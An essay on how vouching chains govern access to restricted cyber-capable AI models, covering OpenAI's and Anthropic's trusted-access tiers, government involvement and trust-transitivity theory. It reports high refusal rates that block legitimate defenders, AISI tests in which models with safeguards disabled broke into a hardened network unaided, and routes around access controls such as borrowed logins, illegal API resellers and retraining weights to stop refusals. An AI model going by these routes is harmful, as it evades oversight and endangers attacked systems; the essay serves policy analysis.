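# How vouching chains fail when they decide who gets dangerous AI capabilities

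## What a vouching chain is

A vouching chain is a series of parties in which each gets access because the one before vouched for it. Banks, intelligence agencies and the volunteers behind early email encryption have relied on such chains, because nobody who guards something valuable can know everyone with a good reason to use it. AI developers now rely on them too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run trusted-access programmes that give approved users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

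Suppose a chain has four parties. An AI developer approves a small firm that tests other companies' networks for weaknesses. The firm's administrator gives an employee a seat, which lets one person use the model. The employee falls behind on a job, brings in a contractor, and lets the contractor work under the employee's login. Nobody has bad intentions, but someone the developer has never heard of is now using a restricted model.

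The developer is the gatekeeper because it controls the capability and makes the final decision on access. The firm is an applicant when it asks for access, and the employee is an applicant when asking for a seat. The administrator is a voucher, a person or organisation whose word counts as evidence that someone else should get access. The contractor applied to nobody and has no role in the scheme. The root is the first party in a chain, which the gatekeeper trusts without anyone vouching for it. The firm is the root if the developer examined it directly. If the developer instead relied on an accreditation body's word that the firm was a competent tester, the accreditation body is the root and adds a link to the chain.

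The developer has direct knowledge of only the first links in the chain. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's trusted-access programme for security work, an organisation submits one application for all its users. After approval, the administrator can add people without a new application. At the two higher levels of access, the administrator may add only members of the team in the application, but an in-house team has to give only its name, its lead and an approximate headcount, not a list of members. OpenAI, too, may verify an enterprise customer as an organisation instead of checking each person's identity. So the developer in the example knows the firm, and knows the employee as an account that the firm's administrator enabled. It does not know the contractor, whose activity will appear in its logs as the employee's.

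Both companies have rules against that last step. OpenAI allows only the person who created an account to use it, and Anthropic wants outside testing firms to submit their own applications. Rules like these give a developer grounds to cut someone off, but they don't let it see who is using an account.

### The four things a vouch may assert

"I vouch for her" can mean at least four things: that she is who she says she is (identity), that she is good at the work (competence), that she means well (intent), and that she will keep her access out of other people's hands (custody). Anthropic collects evidence on all four, though it does not sort the evidence this way, and the mix depends on who is applying and for what.

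| Claim | Evidence that applicants may supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; for an organisation, its legal name, address and registration number | Whether this real person or company is a safe one |
| Competence | Certificates in offensive security, published research, or credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a software flaw | What the skilled person plans to do |
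| Intent | A description of the team's work; for some teams, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance | Whether the description is true, and stays true |
| Custody | A statement that the organisation has certain security controls, such as multi-factor login and frequently replaced access keys | Whether staff keep to the controls when they are in a hurry |

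Identity and competence are easier to verify than intent and custody because they leave records that a stranger can check. Anthropic asks for links to public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. There is no such registry for intent, so the gatekeeper relies mostly on the applicant's own account. For custody, it relies on an attestation, a formal statement by an applicant or voucher that something is true, which the gatekeeper may or may not check. At the higher levels of access, the attestation covers background checks on staff. These checks bear more on intent than on security, but the organisation runs them itself, and Anthropic learns from the attestation only that the organisation runs them.

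A chain fails when someone reads evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. The mistake is easy to make because the evidence is often genuine. A security tester who has earned a certificate and published flaws they found looks trustworthy, but passing an exam in breaking into networks doesn't show which networks the tester will choose to break into, and skill makes a tester with bad intent more dangerous.

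The contractor's case is milder and probably more common. The administrator who assigned the seat knew that the employee worked at the firm and could do the job, but may never have considered whether the employee lends out logins. The developer sees an active seat and treats all four claims as settled. Every statement in the chain could have been true, and the access still leaked because nobody had checked custody at the point where it mattered. Transitive trust, the rule that if A trusts B and B trusts C then A trusts C, leaves out what each party trusts the next to do.

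### Dangerous and dual-use capabilities

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would help its user cause serious harm. Many such capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same skill can be used to protect or to attack. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards either repairing it or breaking in.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who is about to fix the flaws or from someone who has got hold of the code and plans to exploit them. The request doesn't show who owns the code or what will happen afterwards, so a filter that judges the request alone will either let attackers through or obstruct honest work. OpenAI accepts that restrictions of this kind have obstructed honest work. Vouching is used to judge the people who make requests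 instead of the requests themselves.

The stakes have risen quickly. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network named Zero Energy. AISI wanted to find out whether a model could break into a well-designed network in which nobody had deliberately left a way in, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models started with a network connection but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours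 and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Zorz also lists a Windows defence that AISI had turned off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not measure what a member of the public could do with the models.

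That last caveat offers less reassurance about trusted access, because loosening safeguards for approved people is a large part of what these programmes do. Approved users still face limits (for instance, Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data at every level of access), but the conditions they work under are closer to AISI's test conditions than the public's are.

OpenAI has a formal threshold for such capabilities, which it calls "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy runs look a good deal like the second case. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule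 out that the model had reached the threshold.

### Hosted access and possession of the weights

A gatekeeper's options for responding to a mistake depend on the kind of access it has given. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and users send it requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore keep logs, refuse particular requests and close accounts. By default, Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time. A developer can also restrict an account without closing it. For accounts that it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of requests and uses more context in its monitoring.

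Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware and alter it, for example by training it further until it stops refusing requests. Those requests don't pass through the developer, so it can't log them or switch off access. The developer can cancel the holder's licence, but the file will still work. A court might order the holder to delete the file, but that relies on the holder obeying or on someone finding every copy. Revocation, the withdrawal of an approval already given, can therefore be technically enforced only for hosted access.

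Even there, revoking access only prevents future use. If an approved user spends Monday collecting flaws in a bank's software and the developer closes the account on Tuesday, the user still has the list of flaws.

Attackers already use both open models and illegally resold access to hosted ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a rise in these attacks since September. The agency attributed attackers' falling costs largely to easily available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An open model is one whose weights anyone may download. An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model, and an illegal reseller sells that access to people the developer never approved. A developer can close a reseller's account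 after tracing it, but nobody can shut down a model that is already on other people's machines.

This also limits what any vouching chain for hosted access can achieve, because keeping someone out of a restricted model denies them only what it can do beyond the best model they can get some other way. The centre noted that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, which suggests that people can do a good deal of harm without the restricted model.

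### The two kinds of error

A gatekeeper can go wrong by admitting someone harmful or by refusing someone legitimate. With the same evidence, a stricter gatekeeper admits fewer harmful people but refuses more legitimate ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them intend harm, and the check stops nine of those ten while wrongly turning away 5% of the rest. The check then admits one attacker and keeps out about 500 defenders. Whether that is a good result depends on how much damage one attacker can do with the model and how badly those defenders need it. The defenders' need grows as attackers get better tools elsewhere.

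A gatekeeper is more likely to hear about the defenders it blocks than about the harmful people it admits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval does not entirely solve this. Anthropic warns members that their permitted work may still be blocked, and its reviews of offensive testers have been taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its programme's application page, that identification and information about an applicant's work will not prevent all misuse. But an impostor who gets in has every reason to keep quiet, so a gatekeeper that adjusts its checks in response to complaints will tend to become more lenient.

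A gatekeeper may be right to refuse an honest applicant, even if the applicant has reason to feel unfairly treated. Anthropic considers the risk that someone will divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to give up its access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A firm could therefore be exactly what it claims to be and still be refused because its government could force it to hand over its access.

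Vouching chains are attractive largely because they make it easier to avoid refusing legitimate users. If a firm's administrator picks the users, the developer can serve a whole security team without examining each member. But if the developer approves an organisation by mistake, it also lets in everyone that organisation's administrator adds, which can mean up to 75 people at the level that Anthropic offers to penetration testers.

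Other institutions have used chains like these for decades, and their failures are well known. Some references are worthless, some supposedly independent vouchers are the same person, and some people who pass every check go on to do harm. These failures may not all carry over to AI, where vouching chains could be safer in some ways and riskier in others. The developer of a hosted model can log every request, while an agency that grants a security clearance cannot observe everything the holder reads or repeats. But a borrowed login to such a model might give a stranger access to a system that can break into a hardened network in less than a day.

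## Who gets restricted AI models, and who decides

A stranger who wants their own login has to apply for one, and what the developer asks depends on whether the applicant is a person, a company or a government. OpenAI and Anthropic both sort approved applicants into levels, and both have rewritten their rules more than once in 2026. The US government also has a say. For two weeks in June, Anthropic needed its permission to restore anyone's access to its strongest model.

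### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot, with an invitation-only route to its more permissive models. In April, it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). In August, it introduced the current two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The whole programme is now called Daybreak.

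An individual can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18 and to have a paid plan, a well-protected account with a physical security key, and proof of identity. Willison (2026) reports in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that the identity check in April was a photo of a government ID, which an outside firm called Persona processed. Under that arrangement, OpenAI relies on Persona's reading of the document, so even the shortest route into the programme includes an intermediary.

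OpenAI or a contractor can check everything on that list. OpenAI may also ask what defensive work the applicant plans to do, but neither can verify the answer. None of the listed steps measures the applicant's skill at security.

A developer's own checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their holders to apply again, without promising to readmit them. Its notice gives no details of the fault, so outsiders can't tell whether it let in people who should have failed or only left some records incomplete.

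A company supplies more information than an individual does, and more of it is self-declared. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. In the Lithuanian edition of the form, OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the company identifies itself, names a contact, describes its relationship with OpenAI and explains how it plans to use the models. The person who submits the form declares that they have authority to sign and that, after reasonable enquiry, the answers are accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. OpenAI then checks that person's government ID and asks for basic information about the business.

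The ID check ties a real person to the form, which gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible. To learn what the company plans to do, OpenAI starts from the company's own declaration, though it can ask for more documents. Under the contract, a false answer or a failure to report a change is a material breach. The consequences of a breach should matter to a bank, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but they would mean very little to a shell company that someone registered last month to get access.

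After OpenAI approves an organisation, the organisation's own administrators choose which staff or projects get access, and an account owner turns it on.

Red access loosens restrictions on the most dangerous requests far more than Blue access does. In August OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95.0%. OpenAI built the test to measure refusals, so the results reflect the models' willingness more than their skill.

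OpenAI added a step above Red on 5 November, when its *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the model is going first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. Red approval is not enough to use it. OpenAI requires a separate approval, and the organisation's security setup must first pass verification, so at this level OpenAI does not rely solely on the customer's word about custody.

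In April, government applicants to OpenAI were going through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The terms attached to OpenAI's form now include extra conditions for a government version. Its users must be doing authorised defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment, or private infrastructure that a government has validated as needing protection. Contractors may use it, but only for that work. A government that validates private infrastructure is acting as a voucher. The form asks whether an applicant is a government body or is working for one, so a contractor's link to an agency is at first self-reported.

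### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave its Claude Mythos model to organisations that secure the most critical software. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security professionals a single level of access to the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced this arrangement with three tiers, all of which include a Mythos model.

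An organisation submits a single application. Anthropic verifies the identities of the organisation and the applicant, but largely trusts the organisation's description of its work and its security attestation. An organisation that uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must also link its cloud account by running a command or creating a special role in it, which shows that the applicant controls the account.

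Applicants don't have to pick a tier. Anthropic places each organisation in the highest tier that its information supports. This keeps small teams from underselling themselves, but it also means that an organisation that exaggerates its work could gain a higher level of access as well as entry.

People who get seats from administrators don't apply to Anthropic. Glasswing's member organisations also skip the new application, and move into the top tier, Specialized Access, without a fresh review for current models. Anthropic and the US government review every other applicant for that tier in depth. Exempting Glasswing members is probably reasonable, since Anthropic has worked with them for months, but their place in the top tier depends on a decision Anthropic made under an older programme.

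Anthropic also publishes the factors that can lead it to refuse an applicant. They include the risk that someone will divert or compel access, whether the applicant's main business is defence, and whether Anthropic can confirm the applicant's identity.

The rules have changed slightly since October. Anthropic has added Claude Mythos 5.2 to every tier, including the one open to individuals. By contrast, OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users and loosen them only for Red users.

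| Level | Who may apply | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the newest models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only, though a few individuals have it as an exception | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations that already have Red | Separate approval and a verified security setup |
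| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals on a paid plan, organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing and imitation of real attackers |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only | In-depth review together with the US government |

The life sciences have a similar scheme to cybersecurity's. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program, through which vetted customers in areas such as biodefence could get a version of the model with looser biological restrictions. OpenAI said it would consider each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use, and would keep its monitoring in place. As in cybersecurity, intended use is the hardest of these criteria to check.

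### The US government's part

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access to Claude Mythos 5 on national security grounds, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The order also covered a related model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic complied. Two weeks later the government partly reversed the order and let the company offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations it regarded as "trusted". Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) also described the decision as a limited authorisation after a block. Anthropic then began to restore access for those organisations, according to Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

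For those two weeks, Anthropic still controlled the model, but the government had the final say over who could use it. A customer who had passed all of Anthropic's checks and done nothing wrong could still have lost access overnight.

The limits then loosened quickly, at least for the next models. By October, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 generally, with conservative safeguards, and was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved members at every level of its programme, including independent researchers who apply by themselves. Within four months, Anthropic had gone from needing permission to serve about a hundred American organisations to taking applications from individuals for a newer model in the same line.

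US officials still have a role at the top level, Specialized Access. Anthropic works with them to review each new organisation and to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. Its published rules don't cover how the company and the officials divide the work, what the officials look for, or what happens if the two disagree. An organisation that failed this review might never learn whether Anthropic or the government objected.

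Officials also evaluate the models in these programmes. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to Britain's AISI so they could test its capabilities and safeguards. Governments are prospective customers too. In April OpenAI demonstrated the same model to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the US federal government, and it briefed the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). A government that helps decide who gets a model may therefore also want to use it, and may depend on the developer for access.

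### Objective rules or chosen partners

OpenAI set out its position most fully in April, when it said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to avoid arbitrary decisions about access and proposed to rely on clear criteria such as identity verification and know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is before a company serves them. It planned to automate more of this over time.

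OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy plan from the same month, explains the reasoning behind this. Attackers won't wait for defenders to get approval, and they can already do harm with mid-tier models. The strongest capabilities will also spread as competitors catch up and open models improve. On this view, a developer has a temporary lead and should use it to equip as many trustworthy defenders as it can, rather than waste it by limiting the model to a very small group of partners.

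I think the argument about time is strong. The argument for objective criteria is weaker than it looks, because the criteria a computer can apply objectively are mostly about identity. A computer can compare a face with a passport and apply the same test to a freelancer and a bank, which is fairer. But an attacker with a genuine passport and no record will also pass. Once the developer wants evidence of intent or custody, someone has to use judgement, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's listed factors for deciding on access include the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That may be a sensible factor, but it is hard to see how anyone could score it without deciding which applicants matter.

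OpenAI named 17 organisations in its first list of participants in April. Eight were banks or asset managers, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. The rest were technology and security companies, many of them large. This mix followed from OpenAI's plan to give priority to firms whose defensive work protects thousands or millions of others, and to put finance first among sectors. Some smaller security teams did receive credits to spend on OpenAI's models.

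Anthropic's early approach was more explicitly selective. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasted the tightly restricted Mythos with OpenAI's more open but still gated programme. There is a good case for starting small. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's maintainers can fix them for every user. A developer can also watch a few dozen partners more closely than several thousand, and mistakes in admission do less damage when fewer partners are admitted.

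When Anthropic launched a wider support effort in October, it wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). Admitting more defenders won't help much if the slow part is now checking and repairing flaws, since the model they would get is one that finds them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) similarly describes the harder challenge as working out which flaws pose a real threat and fixing those before anyone exploits them.

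The two companies' policies have since become more alike. OpenAI had argued against confining such models to a few partners, but it released GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers. Anthropic began with selected partners and later opened a tier to individuals. Both now give the least restricted access to the fewest people, and they still disagree mainly about where to set the limits.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had proposed roughly this arrangement a year earlier. Under what it calls differential access, a developer deliberately shapes access to favour defenders. The report describes three increasingly restrictive approaches: promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default. Even under the strictest approach, the developer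 gives some defenders priority so that they can prepare before attackers get something similar. The proposal is a good guide to how much to restrict, but it still needs a reliable way to recognise defenders, which vouching is meant to provide.

One argument for giving governments a role is that they may know a respectable-looking company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which Anthropic could hardly discover from a registration number and a selfie. Another is that if an approved customer attacks a power grid, the damage falls on people who never had a contract with the developer, and a company that profits from every approval is not an ideal judge of that risk.

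Officials who decide which organisations to trust might favour their friends. A firm with good contacts in Washington may get onto a list of trusted organisations sooner than an equally careful firm without them. Unless officials publish their criteria, outsiders can't tell a security judgement from a favour. Officials have reason to keep some criteria secret, because an attacker could use them as a checklist. But they could publish the general standard, or let a refused applicant appeal to someone else, while revealing little that an attacker could use.

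Developers can also be suspected of favoring their customers, since they sell other products to many of the firms they vet. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access, but a large customer's application could still get more attention than a small one's.

### Who is refused, or never considered

Individuals lose the most access as the tiers rise. When OpenAI introduced Red in August, it said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations, but it now takes applications for Red only from organisations. Anthropic likewise limits individuals to Defense Access, so an independent researcher can't get its tier for penetration testing, however good their record.

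This can favor a newcomer over an experienced researcher. A freelancer who has spent ten years finding and reporting flaws and a new graduate who joined an approved security company last week might both have Blue access. With GPT-6 Astra, the freelancer gets the standard safeguards, while the graduate can get fewer refusals because OpenAI relaxes this model's safeguards for Blue users whose workspace has Red approval. The graduate's advantage comes entirely from the employer. The rule has some basis, since an employer can supervise staff and has something to lose, but approval of the company provides very little information about either person.

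People who are refused access may not find out why. When someone fails OpenAI's identity check, the company's support staff cannot overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for impostors to learn from each attempt, but also for honest applicants to correct a mistake and for outsiders to find out how often mistakes happen.

Access has been more uneven for foreign defenders. The 100 or so organisations that the US cleared for Mythos 5 in June were American. A hospital in Kenya that runs the same software as one in Ohio has the same flaws to fix, but it was not on the list. OpenAI had meanwhile set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). These are mostly rich US allies. Daybreak is still unavailable in some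 regions, where OpenAI can't approve an account under its current identity and eligibility requirements, regardless of the applicant's record.

Some refusals to grant access abroad are defensible. Anthropic is concerned that a government might force a company to hand over its access, and that risk depends far more on the country than on the company. But a rule based on location will also exclude defenders whom nobody has reason to distrust, and they will still face attackers who can use open models.

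Many small defenders never apply. A town's water utility may have no security staff to describe a defensive workflow and attest to its controls. In April, OpenAI recognised this and proposed to reach small hospitals, school districts and utilities through "trusted intermediaries", such as security vendors and programmes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA supports. Its partner programme, which it expanded in August, works this way. OpenAI approves a security company, which uses the model on its customers' behalf without giving them direct access.

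This arrangement makes sense for a small utility, which needs its flaws fixed and has little use for the model itself. OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether to trust the utility with a dangerous tool, but it still relies on the partner to answer the smaller question of whether the customer owns the systems it wants tested. The utility also needs a relationship with a partner. The partners OpenAI named in August include Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC, and most small towns don't already work with firms like these.

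Both companies have put money or staff into closing this gap. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. It includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes threat warnings to state and local governments in the US. Anthropic is sending engineers to work on site with defenders of power, water and transport systems, and it offers free, regular scans to open-source projects. A volunteer maintainer can request a scan and get the findings without access to the restricted model, so nobody has to vouch for the volunteer as a user.

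## Why assurance weakens as it passes along a chain

When a company joins a trusted-access programme, the developer examines the company and the company picks the users. The developer would like to trust those users because it trusts the company. Computer scientists ran into the same problem in the 1990s, when strangers began exchanging encryption keys over the internet and needed someone to tell them who owned each key.

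### Why trust is not transitive

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) argued against accepting systems in which trust passes along automatically. In such a system, if A trusts B, B can add to the things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) restates the argument with an example in which Alice trusts Bob and believes that Rob is an attacker. If trust is transitive, Alice trusts Rob as soon as Bob decides to, even though she still believes Rob is hostile. If Bob doesn't tell her, she may not find out until it is too late. This rule can't be a good guide to whom Alice should trust, because it leaves her unable to control her own risks.

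An AI developer could easily end up in Alice's position. Suppose it refuses a testing firm because it suspects that a hostile government controls the firm. A consultancy that the developer has approved doesn't know about the refusal and hires the same firm as a subcontractor. If approval were transitive, the consultancy would have overturned the developer's decision.

Real systems often behave as if trust were transitive anyway. *Transitive Trust*, a lecture slide from Columbia University, states as a fact about computer networks that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. This is compatible with Christianson's view, which separates trust from reliance. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. Similarly, a developer relies on a contractor who borrows an employee's login, because the contractor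 could do harm with the model. But the developer has no grounds for trusting the contractor, even with the employee's approval.

Christianson also tries to prove that trust is transitive, to see where the proof breaks. Alice trusts Bob to be both competent and honest, she knows that Bob trusts Carol, and Carol tells her something. Alice reasons that Bob would believe Carol if he heard it, and that she should believe whatever Bob would believe. This apparent proof never uses the assumption that Bob is honest, so it would work equally well if he were a liar.

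Alice can be misled because Carol's words may not mean the same thing to her as they would to Bob. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds the backup copy of Bob's secret key. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters, and Bob knows from an earlier arrangement that this message means she has destroyed the copy. Alice now believes something false, although Bob has told her nothing and Carol has done what Bob trusted her to do. References can mislead an outsider in the same way. A former employer who confirms only the dates of employment may intend a warning that other employers would recognise, but a developer's automated check would record a confirmed work history.

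The problem gets worse when those who vouch form a hierarchy. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular person. Christianson describes a small tree with authority A at the top and authorities B and C beneath it. Edwina is a client of B, and she wants the key of George, who is a client of C. She trusts B to find it, but only C has it, so B has to trust A, and A has to trust C. Edwina therefore has to assume that B is right to trust A and that A is right to trust C, an authority she never chose. The same reasoning applies to every pair of clients, so each client has to trust every authority in the tree.

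An AI developer would build a tree like this if it accepted security testers from any national accreditation body, and those bodies accepted each other's certificates. The most lenient body would then set the standard for all of them, because a tester who expected to fail at home could apply to that body instead.

### Reliance that someone can check

Relying on a stranger is much less worrying if you can check their work. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob issues certificates of compliance with a security standard, and Carol runs the tests for him. Alice relies on Carol, perhaps without knowing that Carol exists. But the tests are public, so Alice can run them herself, or have someone she trusts run them, to find out whether Bob was right to issue the certificate. The number of people between her and the tests then matters very little.

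*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf and may hire other agents to help. An agent's seller has a reason to exaggerate its abilities, and a third party who vouches for it might have taken a bribe. Under the paper's proposal, the third party would publish the test it ran, with everything needed to repeat it, so that others can check the result and rely less on the third party's judgment. This only partly solves the problem, because repeating tests costs money, a dishonest voucher can choose flattering tests, and some abilities are expensive to test.

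In AI access schemes, this helps most with identity and competence, which leave records that a developer can check for itself. The developer can't test what an applicant intends to do in the future, so it still has to trust the voucher about intent, and about much of custody. A long chain therefore weakens assurance most for these claims.

### Being good at a job and being good at judging others

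*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) separates functional trust, or trust in someone to do a thing, from referral trust, or trust in someone to recommend others who can do it. For example, Alice needs her car repaired. She trusts Bob to recommend a mechanic (referral trust), and Bob trusts Eric to repair cars (functional trust). Alice can then reasonably form some trust in Eric, whom she has never met.

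Jøsang sets out when passing trust along like this makes sense:

- Everyone in the chain except the last person to vouch must have referral trust in the next party. The last must have functional trust in the person who will do the job.
- The job must fall within what every earlier party trusted the next one for. Alice may be happy to leave her child with Bob, who takes his car to Eric, but that gives her no reason to trust Eric with a child or a car.
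- Each recommendation should come from first-hand experience, because otherwise people end up repeating each other's opinions.
- Alice should receive the original recommendation unaltered. If Claire recommends Eric to Bob, Bob should pass on what Claire said instead of blending it with his own impression.

Even when all of this holds, Alice should trust Eric no more than the last recommender does, and usually less.

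These conditions explain why the borrowed login is a breach even if everyone involved is honest. The developer has referral trust in the firm's administrator, who has functional trust in the employee. Under Jøsang's rule, the chain ends with the employee. Nobody trusted the employee to choose further users, so the employee's good opinion of the contractor does not justify giving the contractor access. *A Method for Access Authorisation Through Delegation Networks* (Jøsang, Gollmann and Au, 2006) applies the same distinction to access control. The right to admit others is separate from the right to use the resource, and people who hold only the right to admit should not be able to grant themselves access.

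Chains also often fail because trust given for one purpose is extended to others. *Weaving a Web of Trust* (Khare and Rifkin, 1997) gives an example from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web and restricted some pages to member organisations. The computer company Digital was a member, so every machine on its network could read those pages. One of those machines was the crawler that collected pages for AltaVista, a public search engine, and members-only information began to appear in public search results. The consortium had trusted Digital to circulate the pages internally, but its software could not record that limit.

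Recent work on AI agents treats this as a design problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it the transitive delegation problem. When one agent hands part of a task to another, it may also hand over powers the second agent doesn't need, such as permission to change a file it only has to summarise. Several recent proposals address this by narrowing the authority at every step. Lending out a login does the opposite, because the borrower gets all the access the lender had.

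Falcone and Castelfranchi argue in *Transitivity in Trust* that Jøsang's approach is still too simple, because it considers whether a recommender is sincere but neglects whether they are good at judging people. This is a little unfair to the mechanic example, in which Bob has shown Alice that he knows about cars, but she still has no evidence that he knows which mechanics are good. Similarly, a brilliant penetration tester might be hopeless at spotting a colleague who is about to sell their access.

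They also point out that a person's willingness to behave well often depends on who is trusting them. In Christianson's example, Bob honestly recommends Carol's garage after excellent service, but Carol was only so helpful because she fancies Bob. Alice, who goes there on his recommendation, gets worse service even though nobody lied. Similarly, an employee at a security firm may be careful with a restricted model because they like their manager, or because the manager would notice if they weren't. The manager's vouch is accurate when the manager gives it, but neither reason applies to the developer, and the vouch may stop being true if the manager leaves.

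Long chains require a judgement that people are rarely in a position to make. In *Transitive trust and MLM*, Finney (1996) recalls that Phil Zimmermann, who created the email encryption program PGP, insisted that "trust is not transitive". To accept everyone Bob trusts as a voucher, Alice has to judge whether Bob is careful and whether he is good at judging how careful other people are. Finney compares this to multi-level marketing, in which success supposedly depends on teaching your recruits to teach their own recruits to sell. Jøsang treats the ability to recommend as including the ability to recommend other recommenders, so one label covers a chain of any length. This keeps the notation short, but Alice still needs a reason to believe that Bob has this ability.

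Finney saw three options and liked none of them: accept transitive trust and build hierarchies, have one body vouch for huge numbers of people it barely knows, or accept that vouching will only cover a few people. AI developers have tried something close to each. Company administrators who hand out seats form a small hierarchy, automated ID checks cover many people but establish little about each, and Project Glasswing began with a few chosen partners.

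### The cost of longer chains and larger groups

Suppose a chain has five links, and the vouch at each link has a 95% chance of being true. If the links fail independently, the chance that all five vouches are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The whole chain is therefore less reliable than any single link, so the slide from Columbia is too optimistic for a chain like this one when it equates the security of a network of trust with that of its weakest link.

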